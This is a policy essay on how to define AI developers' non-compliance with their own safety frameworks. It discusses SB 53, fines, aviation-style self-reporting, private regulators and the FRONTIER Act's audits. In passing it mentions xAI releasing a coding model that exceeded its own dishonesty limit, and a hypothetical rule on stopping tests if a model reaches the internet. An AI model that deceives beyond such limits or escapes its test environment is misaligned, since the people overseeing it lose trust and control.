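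In Hyperdimensional's *Turning a Blind Eye*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked for the federal government until August 2025, calls overbroad statutes "just weapons". His reason is that everyone violates them all the time and nobody expects officials to enforce them evenly. He was writing about other California laws, including one on pricing algorithms, and considers SB 53 one of the mildest AI bills of its year. But the same objection would apply to a law that punished every broken promise in a company's blog posts. A large developer publishes so many statements that a hostile official could probably always find one it had not kept.

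The narrow definition also leaves companies free to experiment. Wildeford argues that lawmakers need evidence that a safety practice works before they make it compulsory, and that voluntary use can provide this evidence. He cites the National Environmental Policy Act, under which full reviews have sometimes taken more than four or five years and delayed clean energy projects. A developer may be more willing to try an unproven safeguard if it can drop the safeguard without being sued when it turns out to be useless.

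However, under this definition xAI was not non-compliant when it released a coding model that exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty. That is odd, since xAI had written the limit, published it and applied it to its own releases.

Legal duties and promises also overlap, because voluntary standards can count in a negligence case. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, argues that a company increases its own exposure to liability when it publicly acknowledges a catastrophic risk and commits to a safeguard. But negligence law does little about a skipped test that harmed nobody.

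### Adding public promises

Supporters of the middle definition point out that other people act on these promises. A government that believes companies will test their models may decide not to require tests, and an engineer may take a job at the company that seems most careful. A company gains customers, staff and political goodwill from its promises, so it seems fair to hold it accountable for breaking them.

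Developers also know more than anyone else about their models. If a company writes that a model would be too dangerous to release without a particular safeguard, that is good evidence that the safeguard matters. For the same reason, the company can recognize when a rule has become pointless, as critics thought xAI's dishonesty limit was from the start. A sensible version of the middle definition would let a company openly change such a rule before acting against it, but not ignore the rule while it is still on the website.

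People disagree about how much breaking a promise already hurts a company. After the Seoul summit, Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* argued that companies can violate their safety policies "without serious repercussions". A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries called this an oversimplification. The reader replied that a company that breaks its word looks untrustworthy to regulators and employees, and may face claims that it misled customers or, if it is publicly traded, investors. The reader added that large organisations find it hard to abolish teams and procedures once they exist.

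Both views seem partly right. Breaking a promise does have consequences for a developer, but most of them depend on somebody noticing the breach and calling it one, which is an argument for a definition that includes public promises. Competition gives developers a reason to break their promises. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AI developers' voluntary commitments as failing on four of six measures and strained on the other two, and argues that when one company weakens its standards, its rivals face market incentives to follow. Gallagher quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that cut into returns.

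The main objection to the middle definition is that companies will respond by promising less, writing vaguely or saying nothing. There is some evidence for this. Gallagher describes the document that Anthropic wrote for SB 53 as "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy, and OpenAI also keeps many of its most specific promises outside its legal framework. But although the threat of fines may encourage vagueness, removing it would not make companies precise, since nearly all the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues criticised for conditional wording predate SB 53 and its fines.

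Another objection is that counting broken promises as non-compliance exposes the companies with the strictest promises to the most risk. Suppose one developer promises ten safeguards and delivers nine, while a rival promises two and delivers both. Only the first is in breach, although it has far more safeguards in place. Senator Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a law that "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". The law levels the field only partly, because a developer that promises little still has few commitments it could breach.

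A company that wrote the rule itself has a weaker complaint about fair warning. It can still say it did not know an authority would punish a breach, but lawmakers can answer that objection by announcing the penalty in advance and applying it only to later conduct, as California did with SB 53.

### What a fine does to a promise

Whether fines make companies keep their promises or avoid making them depends on the size of the fine, the loss from delaying a release and the reputational benefit of the promise. In a hypothetical example, a developer can promise that an outside firm will test every model before release, or only that the firm will test models "where appropriate". The strict promise improves the developer's reputation, but there is a 20% chance that the outside firm will run late, forcing the developer to delay the release or break its promise. Nobody can prove a breach of the vague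 promise. For simplicity, the example assumes that every breach of the strict promise is discovered and draws the full fine, with no other consequences.

If the test is late, the developer picks whichever is cheaper, the delay or the fine. It therefore makes the strict promise only if:

reputational gain > 20% × (the cost of delay or the fine, whichever is smaller)

| Invented company | Gain from the strict promise | Cost of delay | With no fine | With a $1 million fine |
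|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 million | $600,000 | Promises strictly, skips a late test | Promises strictly, waits for the test |
| B | $100,000 | $600,000 | Promises strictly, skips a late test | Promises vaguely |
| C | $5 million | $20 million | Promises strictly, skips a late test | Promises strictly, skips a late test and pays |

The fine works as lawmakers intend only at Company A. Waiting costs that company less than paying the fine, and the strict promise's expected cost of $120,000 is far below the $5 million gain. For Company B, the same $120,000 is more than the promise is worth, so it switches to the vague wording, and the public loses a promise that the company would have kept four times out of five. Company C breaks its promise and pays the fine.

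The largest developers probably resemble Company C. Gallagher cites reports from early 2026 that Anthropic was taking in nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, it would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes, and delaying a flagship model would cost far more than $1 million.

A bigger fine can change Company C's decision. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, also caps fines at $1 million per violation, but counts each day as a separate violation. Company C could owe $30 million if it left its untested model on the market for 30 days, so it would instead wait for the test, at a cost of $20 million. It would still make the strict promise, because the promise's expected cost of $4 million is less than the $5 million it gains. If the promise were worth only $3 million, however, the bigger fine would lead Company C to choose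 vague wording too.

The chance of being caught matters as much as the size of the fine. If only half of all breaches were detected, a $1 million fine would cost Company A an average of $500,000 per breach. That is less than the cost of the delay, so the company would go back to skipping late tests.

### Adding confidential policies

The argument for the broad definition is that a company's unpublished rules may be the ones its staff actually follow. If only public promises count, a company can publish a few general sentences, put its real standards in a manual that nobody outside can read, and then relax those standards without anyone noticing. As Stelling and colleagues note, a company with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal processes. Under the middle definition, the collapse of those processes would not count as non-compliance.

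But if every broken internal rule counted against the company, its lawyers would want to approve every internal rule. A safety team might write that staff must stop a test at the first sign that a model has reached the internet. Lawyers who expected a regulator to read that sentence after an accident might change "must stop" to "should consider stopping", leaving staff with a worse rule. The argument based on reliance and reputation also does not apply, because the public never relied on a promise it did not see.

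US aviation is one model for deciding when a breach of a company's own rules counts as non-compliance. Federal rules require airlines to follow their own maintenance manuals. These are not public, but an airline must give a copy to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can order changes if it finds the maintenance programme inadequate. If the manual requires a second mechanic to inspect a repair and nobody does, the airline has probably broken federal rules, even if the repair was perfect. Breaching the airline's uniform policy would not break those rules. Whether an internal rule counts depends on its subject and on whether the regulator can see it, regardless of whether it is published.

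The FAA generally does not fine an airline that reports an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops the conduct immediately and agrees on a lasting fix. Similarly, a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can report it within ten days to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it will usually waive the penalty. In both cases the conduct still counts as a violation, so a regulator can be lenient about penalties without narrowing its definition of non-compliance.

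Regulators' leniency toward companies that report their own violations has limits. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, but it kept flying some of them before inspecting them, which an FAA supervisor allowed. The FAA later proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

A similar approach to AI would treat breaches of internal rules on severe risks as non-compliance, require developers to give those rules to a regulator, and excuse honest mistakes that a company reports quickly. For example, when Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late, a regulator could have recorded a minor breach without a fine. SB 53 has no such scheme for developers that report their own breaches.

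The comparison with aviation has weaknesses. FAA inspectors visit airlines and might find a violation anyway, so an airline has a strong reason to report it first. AI developers face much less risk of discovery. Airlines can also draw on decades of accident records to decide which procedures matter, while AI companies are often still guessing. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the aviation reporting system. The database would mainly give insurers data on losses, but it could also show which broken rules tend to precede accidents.

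### Requiring a minimum

The most direct of several proposals for making promises worth enforcing is for the law to specify what a safety framework must contain. ARI, an advocacy group, complains that under SB 53 a company could in effect write that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* adds that the statute does not stop a company from releasing a model that failed the company's own tests, and attributes this gap to politics rather than a technical obstacle.

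In the invented example, if the law required outside testing, Company B could no longer make a vague promise. It would wait for the test, because a delay costs less than the fine. Company C would still skip the test and pay the fine, so requiring minimum content would prevent vague promises but wouldn't fix the problem of small fines.

Ball has argued, in Gallagher's paraphrase, that SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. xAI's short-lived limit on dishonesty supports this argument. If a legislature had written the same benchmark into a statute, every developer might still be optimising for it. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also defends a limited law, but argues that California must keep updating its definition of a frontier model.

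Ball does see a legal use for published safety plans. In a 2024 Lawfare podcast, he called transparency about them "a good idea in general for the industry" and said it would help clarify what reasonable care means. His objection is persuasive against detailed tests written into law, but less so against a general minimum, such as a duty to set some measurable threshold for each severe risk and to publish the result.

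The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid outdated rules by leaving the minimum requirements for frameworks to regulation. A new under secretary at the Department of Commerce would set them within 180 days of enactment and review them at least once a year. This is faster than amending a statute, but a new model can still make a rule obsolete within months.

### Who should write the standards

Gallagher agrees with Ball that policymakers should not write the technical standards, but objects to leaving them to the companies. She prefers the system for company accounts, in which the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit, writes the rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. A company that breaks an accounting rule cannot defend itself, as OpenAI did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, by saying it wrote the rule and meant something else.

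Industry can still influence an independent body. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, cite research showing that industry groups supply 60 to 65% of the responses to the accounting board's drafts. They also argue that private experts should not settle questions of value, such as what counts as discrimination by an algorithm or how much risk is worth taking for faster progress. People disagree about these questions, so Hadfield and Clark want governments that answer to voters to decide them. By contrast, hardly anyone objected when a private institute wrote safety standards for steamboat boilers in 1836, because everyone wanted to prevent explosions.

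Their alternative is a market of licensed private regulators. A government sets the outcome it wants, such as high confidence that a model will not help terrorists make biological weapons. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this, and every developer must hire one. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, while the government audits their results and can revoke their licences. Clark works at Anthropic and so has a stake in how governments regulate AI.

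Under this approach, a developer would comply by satisfying its regulator, whatever it had promised the public. An advocate from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes a version of the idea, describes it in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* as a "crash test" of the products and "not an audit of whether a lab lived up to its word". A company would get no credit for keeping a useless promise and face no penalty for breaking one.

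Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the market for private regulators might fail. If only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, there may not be enough business for several regulators. A regulator might also help its clients cheat so as not to lose them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* considers this second problem a basic flaw in current proposals, since developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk. Insurers would then have a good reason to care about broken safety promises, though they have little data on catastrophic AI accidents to help them set premiums.

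Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme in which certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. In a post on Hyperdimensional, he explains that a private regulator could withdraw this protection from a developer that did not comply, and that the protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. A developer that broke the rules could therefore lose its protection instead of paying a fixed fine, and that loss could matter much more to a large developer. But developers could leave the scheme at any time by giving up the protection, so the rules would bind only those that valued it. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports Ball's general vision but sees limits to it for the most transformative AI systems and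 in settings that governments treat as matters of national security.

By late 2026 a few legislatures had considered parts of these ideas. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut created a pilot with up to five approved verification organisations. Their certification would help companies in court but would not fully protect them. California's SB 813, which would have offered stronger protection, failed.

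### A duty to explain

A more modest proposal is to let companies depart from their promises as long as they explain why. Listed companies in Britain have worked under a similar rule, known as "comply or explain", since the 1990s. Such a rule would have required xAI to say publicly why it released a model that exceeded its limit, instead of leaving critics to compare two documents, but it would not have stopped the release. Companies can also meet such a duty with a few stock phrases unless an outsider checks the explanation.

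The FRONTIER Act would require such a check every year. An independent auditor would report whether a large developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, and would describe and explain any material deviations. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The word "substantially" would let the auditor overlook trivial lapses, so a company with many detailed rules would be less exposed than if every breach counted. Explaining a deviation would not excuse it, because the bill also requires developers to comply with their frameworks.

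Such an audit cannot fix an undemanding framework, and Gallagher expects Anthropic would pass because it designed its compliance framework to be easy to follow. The bill therefore adds a second check for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. At least every six months, a licensed verification organisation would judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Careful reviewers could easily disagree when applying that standard.

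The developer would still choose and pay this reviewer, which AI Frontiers objects to. But the bill gives the reviewer a reason to criticise its client in writing. If a model later proves unacceptably dangerous, the reviewer could lose its licence unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

Some in the industry think these measures go too far. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. Much of the cost of audits would fall on companies that already keep their promises, because an auditor has to examine every developer's records equally thoroughly.
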